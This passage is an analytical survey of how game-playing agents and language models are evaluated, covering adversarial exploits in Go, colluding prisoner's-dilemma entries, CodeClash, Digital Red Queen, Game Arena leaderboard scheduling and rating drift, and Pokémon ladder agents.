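The main objection to worst-case tests is that an agent may never face its worst opponent. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their search. Slumbot and Act1 did well in competition despite being extremely exploitable. Local best response would have been little help in predicting which program would win a tournament.

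Whether a shifting meta-game finds such weaknesses depends on how common the vulnerable agent is. The usual argument, which is plausible, is that it tends to find them because developers look for ways to beat an agent once it is common, when beating it improves their results more. Suppose an exploiter wins 97% of its games against one agent and 10% against everyone else. In a round-robin of 39 agents, it would average about 12% and finish near the bottom. It would outscore an entrant that averages 50% only if the target made up more than 46% of its opponents. A round-robin therefore gives developers little reason to build a pure exploiter.

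The reply is stronger when a player can use the exploit selectively. One of the Go researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and learned the ring attack without a computer's help. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others used the attack against several Go programs. A person who knows the attack can still play normally against everyone else, so learning it doesn't weaken their play in other games. A language model whose prompt described a rival's weakness could also use the exploit selectively, provided it could recognise the rival.

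The Go case supports both sides, because a serious weakness can stay hidden through years of ordinary play, but knowledge of it can spread quickly once someone publishes it. An average score is probably the better guide to the next tournament if the entrants stay much the same. A worst-case search matters more for an agent that many people will face repeatedly, with money at stake and time to study it. Agents that learn from their opponents raise a further problem, because an opponent may influence what they learn.

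### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game. With three players this guarantee can disappear.

In a simple three-player game, each player chooses heads or tails. A player who differs from the other two collects one chip from each of them. If all three match, no chips change hands. When everyone chooses at random, each player expects to break even and none can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players agree that one will always choose heads and the other tails, the third player will match one of them with either choice and lose a chip to the pair every round, even when playing the equilibrium strategy.

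The two don't need an agreement, since fixed habits would have the same effect. A search with one adversary would find no way to exploit the random player, while a search with two would find a loss of one chip per round. So an evaluator has to say how many seats the adversary controls, whether its players can coordinate and who occupies the other seats.

*ApproxED* (2023) defines exploitability as how much players can gain by each changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This definition works for any number of players, but it describes the whole table rather than one agent. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the idea to three-player Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training a separate adversary for each seat against fixed versions of its own agent, Solly. The adversaries won about 1.0 per round on average against an early version, and later versions were harder to exploit. The result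 covers one opponent changing its play, not two working together.

In Werewolf, the werewolves cooperate in secret, so a thorough search would have to train both of them together. It would also need to test the agent separately in the villagers' roles, because an agent that lies well may be easy to fool.

Negotiation causes a different problem, even with two players. One side's gain need not be the other's loss, so the opponent that earns the most may not be the one that harms the agent most. In the coin game, two greedy players average 27.5 points each per round, while two fully cooperative players average about 50. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define in such games. An evaluator can at least report both how much each adversary gained and how much the agent lost.

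## Tournaments in which the entrants revise their strategies

A search for a best response varies the opponent while the agent stays fixed. Other researchers let all entrants revise their strategies between rounds, so they can record how the meta-game changes during the experiment.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. On each move, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always earns more points on a single move, but in a long match the other player can retaliate.

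Axelrod's first tournament was a round-robin with 14 entries. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament. It drew 63 entries, many of them from people who knew how the first had ended, and Tit for Tat won again.

The ranking used average points, which suited Tit for Tat. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it can never outscore its opponent within a match, and it would have had no wins if the ranking had counted matches won.

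In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of its 63 entries. Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. The reruns differed only in the random choices that some programs make, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. The original runner-up, Champion, fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues had corrected a fault in its code, which failed to reset a counter between matches, but nobody knows whether the fault affected the original result.

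The mix of entries also helped Tit for Tat. Many entrants had designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate well with programs like it, and on average the players cooperated on 75% of moves. The entries were also less varied than their number suggests. Axelrod found that a program's scores against five of them explained about 98% of the variation in overall scores, and 96% in the reruns.

Knight and colleagues then changed the field and the rules. The table shows the rank of the two leading programs.

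| Tournament | Tit for Tat | Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|
| Original 63 entries, average of the reruns | 1st | 2nd |
| With a small collection of later strategies added | 4th | 2nd |
| Original entries, with 1% of moves flipped at random | Below 10th | 10th |
| 272 strategies | Below 16th | 16th |

Random errors hurt Tit for Tat because two copies of it can keep punishing each other for a single accidental defection. Borufsen's program usually plays like Tit for Tat but has ways to end such exchanges. Every 25 moves, it also checks whether the opponent seems to be playing at random or mostly defecting, and if so, starts defecting. These additions helped it little in Axelrod's cooperative field. Knight and colleagues point out that the test with errors is a little unfair to the original entrants, who might have written different programs if they had known about the errors.

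Most of the top strategies in the 272-strategy tournament were developed by automated training against large collections of known strategies. They had probably practised against many of their tournament opponents, which the StarCraft programs in StarSkirmish could also do.

Knight and colleagues also added between one and four newer strategies to the original field, in every possible combination. Tit for Tat won 85% of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These figures use scores averaged over 250 repetitions, whereas the 63% in the reruns reflects luck in single tournaments. The 85% is therefore not comparable with the 63%, although they describe it as an increase. On averaged scores, Tit for Tat wins the original tournament every time, so adding a single newcomer moved it out of first place in 32 of 209 cases, even though the newcomer itself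 won none of them.

### The 2004 contest and entrants that lose on purpose

A 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest marked the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work and included random errors. Researchers at the University of Southampton won with programs that colluded, according to the university's announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*. They submitted 60 of the 223 entries, all slight variations on one design, according to the news report *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each of these programs opened with a known sequence of five to ten moves so that the others could recognise it.

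When two of Southampton's programs met, one kept cooperating while the other defected, which gave the second program the maximum score. Against outsiders, they defected at once to hold down the outsiders' scores. A forum thread from the time, *TFT KO'd by TSG in IPD* (2004), reports that Southampton took the top three places, while many of its sacrificed programs finished at the bottom.

With Axelrod's payoffs, a program earns 5 points per move from a partner that sacrifices itself, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. If 50 of a program's 222 opponents sacrifice themselves, its average rises by 2 × 50/222, or about 0.45 points per move. In the reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, only 0.14 points separated first place from 15th.

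Whether Southampton played well depends on what the contest was meant to reward. John Quiggin commented under the blog post *Iterated PD* (2004) that the colluding programs apparently had a low average score and won only because the contest counted top places. Ranking teams by their average score would have removed the incentive to sacrifice programs, but organisers would need to know which entries belong together, which can be difficult. Slany, who had entered a group strategy in a similar contest in 1988, showed with a co-author that no general procedure can recognise every disguised case of collusion.

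Czarnecki and colleagues' proof that games contain long cycles also relies on players who signal with their early moves and then lose on purpose. They thought people were unlikely to play this way, but the Southampton team had a good reason to. In the earlier example of clones, copies of B helped A just by playing normally. A company with several models on a leaderboard could therefore affect the ratings whether or not its models lose on purpose.

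### Revising code between rounds in CodeClash

Axelrod's entrants could revise their strategies once, whereas *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 14 chances to revise. In each round, two models each edit their own program, and the programs then compete, usually over many games. The models receive the game logs before the next round but can't see each other's code. Each model carries over nothing from earlier rounds except what it has written into its own files, and it can use at most 30 commands per round for reading, testing and editing.

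Eight models from 2025 played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds each across six arenas: BattleSnake, Core War, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. The table shows their Elo ratings overall and in two of the arenas.

| Model | Overall | Core War | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 |
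| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 |

The top three models have similar ratings, and first place went to a different model in 10–16% of the resampled data sets. Yang and colleagues fitted the ratings to tournaments won, not rounds won. This was sensible because the rounds within a tournament are far from independent, since one model often wins nearly all of them. Counting 15 rounds as 15 separate games would have made the ratings look much more precise than they are.

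The results do not show clearly whether the programs improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won more often in later rounds and GPT-5 won less often, but a win rate depends on the opponents as well as the program. GPT-5 may have made its program worse, or it may have improved it more slowly than its opponents improved theirs.

Yang and colleagues argue that the models adapt poorly, because they rarely recover from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, no model won the next round more than 15% of the time.

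These numbers are weaker evidence of poor revision than they seem. A model that never changed its program could win every round against 71% of its opponents and lose every round against the rest. It would then win 71% of rounds overall but none after a loss. A low recovery rate may therefore only mean that the weaker program usually stays weaker, even when both models revise sensibly. Freezing one program after the first round while the other model keeps revising would show how much revision helps.

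The records of how the models worked are better evidence of a problem. GPT-5 labelled these records, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in 88–94% of a sample. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth. In nearly 80% of rounds, nothing o3 had read or tested supported its edits. Yet o3 came third, so careless revision cannot explain much of the ranking.

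Access to the opponent's code did not help every model. In an experiment with three models in one arena, each model could read the program its opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5 read this code in only 13% of rounds, and its share of rounds won rose by 8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99% of rounds, and its share fell by 2 points. Each pair of models played only ten tournaments, so these changes could be due to chance.

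The lead also changed more often when more programs competed. In Core War, the winner differed from the previous round's winner 18% of the time with two players and 48% with six. Some increase is inevitable, because if the players were equally strong and the rounds independent, the winner would change 50% of the time with two players and 83% with six. The observed rates are about 36% and 58% of these chance rates, so an early lead may still have been somewhat less secure with six players.

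For comparison with people, the models climbed a ladder of human-written programs in two arenas, starting from the weakest. Each model revised its program over seven rounds against one opponent before moving to the next. No model finished either ladder, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top model in the main ranking, won no rounds against one expert's program.

The models' exact ranks are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini got furthest, reaching rank 57 of 58 in RobotRumble and 260 of 264 in Core War, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 43 and 205. They describe the ranks as counting up from the weakest program, which would put GPT-5 mini just below the best human programs and well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would nearly reverse the models' order in the main tournament, and it fits badly with the conclusion that a substantial gap to human experts remains. If rank 1 is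 the strongest program, both problems disappear, and the models beat only the weaker part of the ladder. The best human code was still ahead under either reading, but this result applies only to the models tested, which companies have since replaced.

### Replaying old versions

In the earlier example, a developer cycled through A, B and C, and each new version beat the previous one 70% of the time. A developer whose every version was 147 Elo points stronger than the last would see the same 70% win rate. The table shows the newest version's score against older ones in both cases.

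| Opponent | Going round a cycle | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 70% | 70% |
| Two versions back | 30% | 84% |
| Three versions back | 50% | 93% |

A test against the previous version alone can't tell the two apart. Replaying an older champion can.

When two agents adapt to each other, an all-generations table can show whether they are improving. It has a row for every version of one agent and a column for every version of the other. The matches played in the competition lie on the diagonal, where both versions come from the same round. If both agents improve at the same pace, scores on the diagonal stay at 50%, as if neither had improved. The rest of the table shows the improvement, because later versions of each agent do better against any given version of the other. If the agents are cycling, their scores rise and fall along a row or column.

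A 15-round CodeClash tournament would give a table of 225 cells, and the competition itself fills 15 of them. Filling the rest would take little compute, since the programs are files and no language model has to run. It would also resolve the question that the win rates leave open. If the agents are themselves language models, replaying requires access to old models, which providers eventually withdraw.

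Since an agent can beat all its ancestors and still lose to an unfamiliar style, an evaluator also needs held-out opponents.

### Digital Red Queen

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used held-out opponents in this way in *Digital Red Queen*. Their game is Core War (1984), in which two or more small programs share one computer memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing an instruction. Each program tries to be the last one running, and can overwrite any cell, including its opponent's code.

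The method starts from one program. In each round, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrites candidate programs, and a simulator tests them in battles against earlier winners. To avoid settling on one idea too soon, the search keeps the best candidate of each type, classified by how much memory the program touches and how many parallel processes it starts. The round's winner joins the list of opponents for the next round and is not revised after that. The researchers varied the number of earlier winners each new program faced, from one (the latest) to ten.

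Kumar and colleagues first evolved programs in a single round against one fixed opponent, repeating this for each of 294 human-written programs. At least one evolved program won or drew against 96% of these opponents, but the average evolved program did so against only 28%. Testing only against the opponent used for training would have made the method look almost perfect.

They then ran the full method from 96 different starting programs. To measure generality, they played each winner one on one against 317 human-written programs it had not met, and counted the share it beat or drew with. Average generality rose over the rounds, regardless of how many earlier winners were in the training battles. One of the better programs beat 80% of the human-written ones and drew with another 4%. Core War programs are public, so the language model might have seen some in training, but this probably mattered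 little, because the programs it wrote without evolution beat an average of only 1.7% of the human-written ones.

Kumar and colleagues also found that programs from separate runs became more alike in behaviour, which they described by each program's list of scores against the 317 opponents. The programs' code did not become more alike, as measured by a text-embedding model. Similar scores don't prove similar tactics, though, and the trend is weak. It appears only in the average over many runs, and on the fitted curve full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. CodeClash reports that models' programs grew less alike as tournaments went on, but it compared only the code, so those programs may have behaved more similarly than their code suggests.

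Training against up to ten earlier winners, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of three-way cycles among the winners by 77%.

Much of this drop in cycles follows from the training goal. If every new winner beat all its predecessors one on one, there would be no cycles, even if none of the programs could beat anyone else. The drop is therefore good evidence that the method works as designed, but the evidence for general strength comes from the 317 unseen programs. Generality also rose when programs trained only against the latest winner, even though cycles were common in that setting, so finding a cycle doesn't show that an agent has stopped improving.

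### Selection among language models

In some experiments the players stay the same and only their numbers change. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in this way. Six of them started with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, including Tit for Tat, and two copies each of two language models. After every round-robin, each strategy's number of copies changed according to

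*N*′ = *N* × (*F*/*F̄*)²

where *F* is the strategy's average score per move and *F̄* is the average of *F* over all the strategies present. This resembles replicator dynamics, but it works in steps and rounds *N*′ to a whole number.

The models knew the chance that a match would end after each move. The table shows the newer pair of models after five phases.

| Chance of ending | GPT-4o mini: copies | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Gemini 2.5 Flash: copies | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation |
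|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 88% | 2 | 85% |
| 25% | 2 | 87% | 2 | 77% |
| 75% | 0 | 96% | 16 | 2% |

When matches were likely to end after one or two moves, Gemini almost always defected and took over most of the population, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that Gemini adapts to its circumstances and GPT-4o mini doesn't. The difference in cooperation rates is too large to be luck. The population counts are less reliable, because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once and a small early difference can grow over several phases.

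Gemini's success also shows that a strategy can spread by outscoring its rivals while its own average score falls. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that defects on the first move, so by the end nearly every move must have been a mutual defection. Mutual defection earns each player 1 point, compared with 3 for the cooperation that had disappeared.

At 25%, every strategy stayed at two copies throughout. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest that this setting balances cooperation against exploitation, but rounding could produce the same result. A strategy with two copies needs a score about 12% above average to gain a third. One that scores 10% above average reaches 2.42 copies, and rounding returns it to two in every phase. Without rounding, its number of copies would more than double after four updates. Repeating the tournament with a larger population would show whether the balance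 is real.

The seventh tournament started with four copies of each of three language models, plus a program that infers its opponent's strategy and a random player. All three models cooperated on more than 92% of moves. Gemini finished with six copies, Claude 3 Haiku with five and GPT-4o mini with three. These models are small and now old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

### Choosing a model against an opponent that adapts

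A company that uses language models can also adapt by switching between them. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied programs that pick one of ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in each round without knowing the opponent's choice. The researchers first had every model play every other in five games, and found that the best choice depends heavily on the game. The smallest Granite model came first in Chicken and in a sealed-bid auction, while Llama 3.3 70B came first in Cournot Duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce and extra output lowers the price for both.

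They then compared several selection methods. Thompson sampling, the simplest of the successful ones, keeps a range of plausible payoffs for each model, draws a random value from each range and picks the model with the highest draw. It assumes that payoffs stay the same. Two variants are meant for changing conditions; one uses only recent rounds, and the other gradually discounts old ones. A fourth method, EXP3, does not assume stable payoffs and can cope with an opponent that changes them deliberately.

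The table below shows the results in Cournot Duopoly against opponents that also used selection methods. Net gain weights the game's payoff and savings on model cost equally. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Net gain | Payoff in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 72.4 | 47.1 |
| Thompson sampling, recent rounds only | 65.9 | 33.2 |
| Thompson sampling, old rounds discounted | 63.1 | 27.5 |
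| EXP3 | 60.2 | 22.1 |
| Language model as selector | 40.9 | 19.6 |

The methods built for change did worse than the one that assumes nothing changes, possibly because discarding old rounds wastes trials. With ten models and 300 rounds, each model gets an average of 30 trials, and a method that discards old rounds has to keep retesting weak models. If the opponent soon settles on one or two favourites, little changes after that and the old rounds remain useful.

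The experiment cannot establish this as a general rule. It covers one game, and each pairing of methods ran only once because more runs would have cost too much. The published margins of error are small, about one point for net gain, but each round depends on what the method learned earlier in the run, so a lucky start could affect all 300 rounds. In their single-round tests of fixed models, Mammadli and colleagues had found that the number of detectable differences levelled off only after about 150 repetitions.

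A more direct test would force the opponent to switch models at a known round and measure how long each method takes to recover. If plain Thompson sampling still performed best, the case against forgetting would be much stronger. Even against opponents that never changed, Thompson sampling did not beat the best single model in Cournot Duopoly, so a company that already knew which model suited the game would have done better to use that model throughout.

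## Leaderboards and ladders followed over time

CodeClash set when entrants could revise their programs and kept the rest of the test fixed. Public leaderboards are less controlled, because companies release and withdraw models when it suits them and the organisers keep changing their software. Game Arena's combined leaderboard started with 23 models and had 39 by 11 November 2026, after six more waves of additions. Plomecka and colleagues report the ratings at both points, which shows how much they changed and, to some extent, why.

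### How the scheduler divides up the matches

Game Arena's scheduler gives fewer matches to pairs of models whose order is already clear. It treats each game separately. About every four minutes it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the finished matches and calculates its confidence in the order of each pair:

*q* = Φ(|*d*| / √*V*)

Here *d* is the fitted difference in strength, *V* is the approximate variance of that difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pair that has not met yet starts at *q* = 0.5.

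While *q* is 0.95 or lower, the pair keeps its full target of 40 matches in most games, 80 in Four in a Row and Bargaining, and 200 in poker. Above 0.95, the scheduler multiplies the target by 1 − *x*³, where *x* = 20(*q* − 0.95). This leaves 94% of the target at 97% confidence, 78% at 98% and 49% at 99%. At 98%, for example, a target of 40 falls to 30, so a pair that has already played 24 matches plays six more. If later results lower the confidence, the target rises again and the matches resume.

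By November the platform had played 147,015 matches. Playing every scheduled pair to its full target would have taken 384,200, so the scheduler saved 61.7% of the matches. That figure is a little too high because of a counting error in two team games, Word Association and Coin Game. In these games two copies of one model play against two copies of another, and the scheduler counted each match as four separate results. It therefore overestimated how certain the results were and stopped scheduling matches too early. In the other eight games, it saved 61.9%. If every pair in the team games had played its full target, the overall saving would have been 53.3%. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that a correct count would have saved 58.9%.

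A more basic limitation is that the scheduler's confidence about which of two models is stronger comes mostly from their results against other models. In the replay of an earlier chess tournament, it stopped pairing models more than 400 rating points apart after an average of 2.4 matches. Two or three matches are too few to distinguish a weakness against a particular opponent from bad luck. The scheduler therefore collects the least evidence about pairings in which a low-rated model might regularly beat a high-rated one, which would reveal the most surprising cycles.

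### What happened to the ratings

Fifteen of the original 23 entries stayed the same, and the other eight models re-entered with an updated harness. The table shows some of the changes. In both releases, the average rating of the 15 unchanged entries is fixed at 165.5.

| Model | Harness | First release | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Unchanged | 310.6 | 283.6 | −27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unchanged | 243.3 | 221.8 | −21.5 |
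| o3 | Unchanged | 151.8 | 164.5 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Unchanged | 62.2 | 81.4 | +19.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | Updated | 60.3 | 80.9 | +20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Updated | 96.9 | 178.2 | +81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Updated | 45.6 | 146.9 | +101.3 |

Neither GPT-5.5 nor its harness changed, and the 95% intervals for its two ratings don't overlap, so luck in the matches probably doesn't explain its drop in rating. Because the anchor holds the average rating of the 15 constant, their gains and losses have to cancel out. Neither GPT-5.5's loss nor GPT-5.4 mini's gain of 19 points is a sign that the model itself got worse or better. The gap between the highest and lowest ratings of the 15 shrank from 248 points to 202.

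Only two of the 105 pairs among the 15 models switched order: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview passed GPT-5.6 Sol, and o3 passed Grok 4.5. This is weaker evidence than it appears that rankings survive a large change of opponents, because part of the stability comes from reused matches. The November calculation included 28,573 earlier matches among the 15 models and only 2,081 new ones, so about 93% of its direct evidence about their order was carried over.

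**The harness**

All eight re-entered models gained between 20 and 101 points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 21st to 13th among the original 23 names and going from 66 points behind GPT-5.6 Terra to 33 points ahead. Across all 23 names, 34 of 253 pairs changed order, and 32 of those involved at least one re-entered model.

The harness accounts for only part of these gains. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 mini started within two points of each other and gained almost the same amount, although only Grok had a new harness, so the update may not have helped Grok at all. If the change of pool added about 20 points to a low-rated model's score, roughly 80 of the 101 points Claude Opus 4.6 gained could be due to the harness, which is still more than the gap between first and second place in November.

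**The allocation of matches.** In the simulated re-entries described earlier, the top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their official ratings, while GPT-5.6 Luna, near the bottom, ended 22 points above its own. The simulation generated results from each model's fitted strength in each game, so the models' abilities did not change.

For example, suppose X beats Y 95% of the time in checkers and 50% of the time in Dark Hex. After 20 matches of each, X's expected overall score is 72.5%, a lead of 168 points. If the scheduler stops after two checkers matches because X is clearly ahead, X's expected score over the remaining total of 22 matches is 54%, a lead of about 28 points. The leaderboard gives each game the same total weight, but this doesn't solve the problem because pairs with more matches still count for more within a game.

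In the simulation, 98% of matchups between models rated at least 400 points apart in a game stopped after two matches. The live system played an average of 6.9 matches in such matchups, because it starts new matches before earlier ones have finished. The 61 to 71 points therefore measure the difference between two ways of scheduling, and a real newcomer would probably be affected less. Luck in the simulated matches had little effect, since replacing their results with expected scores moved no model's final rating by more than 2.5 points.

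### Why these comparisons are not clean experiments

GPT-5.5's rating changed by 27 points as sixteen new models arrived, eight old opponents came back stronger, and the scheduler redistributed the matches. Concentrating matches on close opponents pulls strong models' ratings down and weak models' ratings up, and the ratings of the 15 unchanged entries moved in roughly this way. Some of the apparent effect of the new opponent pool could therefore come from how the matches were allocated.

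The set of games also changed. Claude Opus 5 no longer has any Word Association results in the November data. The poker results stop on 8 October, a month before the others, and 11 of the 16 newcomers have no poker results. A model that is good at poker could gain or lose overall points simply because its opponents' records cover different games.

The order in which models arrived doesn't help much to separate these causes. The wave that brought the re-entries also brought eight new models, and it reordered about 18 of the 325 existing pairs. None of the other five waves after the first release reordered more than seven. But the re-entry wave was by far the largest, so the newcomers may have caused some of the extra movement.

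A researcher could answer part of the question from the stored matches with little extra work. They could fit ratings to the 15 unchanged entries alone, then add the newcomers' matches, then replace the old harness results with the new ones, noting how the ratings change at each step. The order of the steps might affect the results, so they could try more than one. To study allocation, they could give every pair equal weight within each game, although pairs with only two matches would then add a lot of noise.

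Measuring the effect of the harness requires new matches. The cleanest test would enter the same model twice, once with the old harness and once with the new one, against the same opponents in the same week. The number of matches required is an obstacle. Replacing the eight models' results against the original pool took 34,725 matches, more than 40% of the 81,636 needed for all 16 newcomers. A smaller test with two or three models and a dozen opponents would be enough to estimate the effect's size.

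### When a model retires

The platform retired six models in early October: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 Reasoning. Their results still count, and their ratings can still change as later matches alter the estimates for their former opponents.

Three of the six retired models, o3, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.20 Reasoning, belong to the group of 15 that anchors the rating scale, so retiring them weakens the anchor. Gemini 4 Carbon's 260-point lead over o3 implies an expected score of about 82% against it, but the two never played each other. The estimate comes from shared opponents and chains of other matches. It is reliable only if rating leads add up from one opponent to the next, and Game Arena can no longer check it with a direct match.

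In November, 12 of the 15 were still playing, so there is no immediate problem, but one will grow as more of them leave. Once the last one retires, new models will connect to the original scale only through models that joined later, and errors can accumulate across those links.

Game Arena could reduce the damage by scheduling a final set of matches between each departing model and the newest models. It could also keep some anchors that no provider can withdraw, such as models with downloadable weights or the fixed bots discussed earlier. Old anchors eventually lose most of their value, though, because matches against an anchor provide little information about the rating of a model that wins them all. Game Arena therefore needs to add new anchors while the old ones can still play them.

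### Pokémon and a meta-game with records

On human ladders, opponents change every day and nobody schedules them. Competitive Pokémon is a useful case because its players keep unusually good records of what they use. Each player brings a team of creatures with particular moves, abilities and items, and both players choose their actions at the same time. Most battles take place on Pokémon Showdown, a website with thousands of daily players and a separate ladder for each set of rules.

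The community tracks how often players use each Pokémon, both to follow trends and to judge proposed rule changes. Smogon, the fan community that regulates many formats, uses these statistics to sort Pokémon into tiers. The meta-game therefore shapes the rules, which in turn change which teams are worth playing.

Agents use the same records. FoulPlay, a search program, estimates the hidden details of an opponent's team from usage statistics, teams posted on forums and replays of old battles. Running it with last year's statistics against this year's players would show directly how much outdated data worsens an agent's performance.

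Researchers have tested several kinds of Pokémon agent against people. *PokeLLMon* (2024) gave a language model a text description of each battle, and *PokéChamp* (2025) combined language models with a search through possible moves. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues trained Metamon's neural networks on recorded human battles and then on self-play (*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, 2025). *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers the official tournament format, VGC, in which each side has two Pokémon on the field at once. *PokaiTrainer* is a search agent for the same format.

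| Source | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *PokeLLMon* | Ladder players, January 2024 | Won 48.6% of 105 battles |
| *PokéChamp* | Ladder players, recent singles format | Projected Elo of 1300–1500 |
| Grigsby and colleagues | Ladder players, four oldest generations of the game | 64–80% chance of beating a random opponent |
| Angliss and colleagues | A professional VGC player | Won when limited to one team |
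| *PokaiTrainer* | Ladder players, VGC, summer 2026 | Won 59% of 150 best-of-three sets, Elo of 1350–1400 |

These results can't be ranked against each other because they cover different formats, and Grigsby and colleagues warn that Showdown's Elo ratings are not comparable across formats.

A raw win rate is the least informative of these measures. Showdown tends to match players with similar ratings, so a player whose rating has settled wins about half of their battles, whether they are a beginner or an expert. Without the opponents' ratings, *PokeLLMon*'s 48.6% win rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent plays. It is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 58%.

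Showdown also reports GXE, an estimate of the chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, which corrects for this matchmaking. Metamon's first networks had a GXE of 41–58%, depending on the generation of the game, and training on self-play raised this to 64–80%. The best human players had a GXE of 74–90% in early 2025. GXE is easier to interpret than a raw win rate, but it still depends on who is on the ladder. The old formats that Metamon plays have few casual players, and many of the low-rated accounts are experienced players' second accounts.

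*PokaiTrainer*'s win rate is consistent with its rating. It won 59% of sets against opponents who averaged about 1320 points, which implies a rating of roughly 1385. One of its accounts reached 1492 and entered the format's top 500, but dropped out within ten sets. Reporting only that peak would have overstated the agent's strength by about 100 points.

The ladder was less useful for comparing two versions of the agent. In private tests, a version with more search won 59.6% of its games against the standard one. The standard version won 53% of its ladder games, so the version with more search should have won about 63% if its advantage had carried over. It won 56%. Each version played fewer than 180 ladder games, which leaves a margin of error of more than seven points either way, so the advantage may have shrunk against people or may just have been hard to detect.

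### Unfamiliar teams and prepared opponents

A Pokémon agent has to handle different teams as well as different players. Angliss and colleagues estimate that VGC allows about 10¹³⁹ teams. Their agents beat a professional player when both training and testing used a single team. Performance fell noticeably as the number of teams increased, and even the method that had worked best with one team struggled.

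An agent that beats experts in one match-up may not do as well in others, because it can memorize the details of that match-up, and a new team changes which moves are good throughout the game. Human experts also find it hard to switch between many teams, so the fairest comparison would give both sides the same unfamiliar teams.

*PokaiTrainer* used teams of middling strength in its main ladder runs. A further run with the teams that had done best in its own simulations won 56.3% of 142 sets, slightly less than before. The difference is well within the range of chance, but there is no sign that stronger teams helped. Teams that do well in self-play may be better suited to the agent's own habits than to the teams people bring.

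Angliss and colleagues fairly criticise earlier work for relying on ladder opponents, who are often casual players of widely varying skill. Another limitation is that ladder opponents seldom know they are facing a program. *PokaiTrainer* used a fresh account for each run and did not tell opponents that they were playing an agent, so nobody could study it in advance. Its win rate did not fall over a three-game set, which suggests that people had trouble adapting to it that quickly. *PokaiTrainer* reports that strong players did adapt to the *VGC-Bench* agent over a few games and beat it.

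An anonymous ladder run is a good measure of how an agent does against whoever is online, but it doesn't show how the agent would do after players learned its weaknesses, as happened with KataGo. A second series against the same players, who could study the earlier games, would come closer to showing this.

### Later periods and changing rules

Metamon's training data came from 475,000 battles played between 2014 and September 2024. Pooling them assumes that teams and playing styles stayed the same for ten years. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but say it may be close enough in the old formats, which players have been refining for well over a decade. An agent trained the same way for a format whose rules change often would have a larger share of outdated data.

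GXE figures from a December 2025 version of Metamon give some idea of what happened afterwards. They measure play against people in the first four generations of the game.

| Version | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| December 2025 | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% |

The newer version looks better in the first two generations and slightly worse in the others. It may have traded some skill in one format for skill in another, especially since it also learned a much newer format, where its GXE is 71%. The human players may also have improved or become used to such agents, and differences of one or two points could be noise. Running the 2024 version and the new one on the ladder at the same time would resolve most of this uncertainty.

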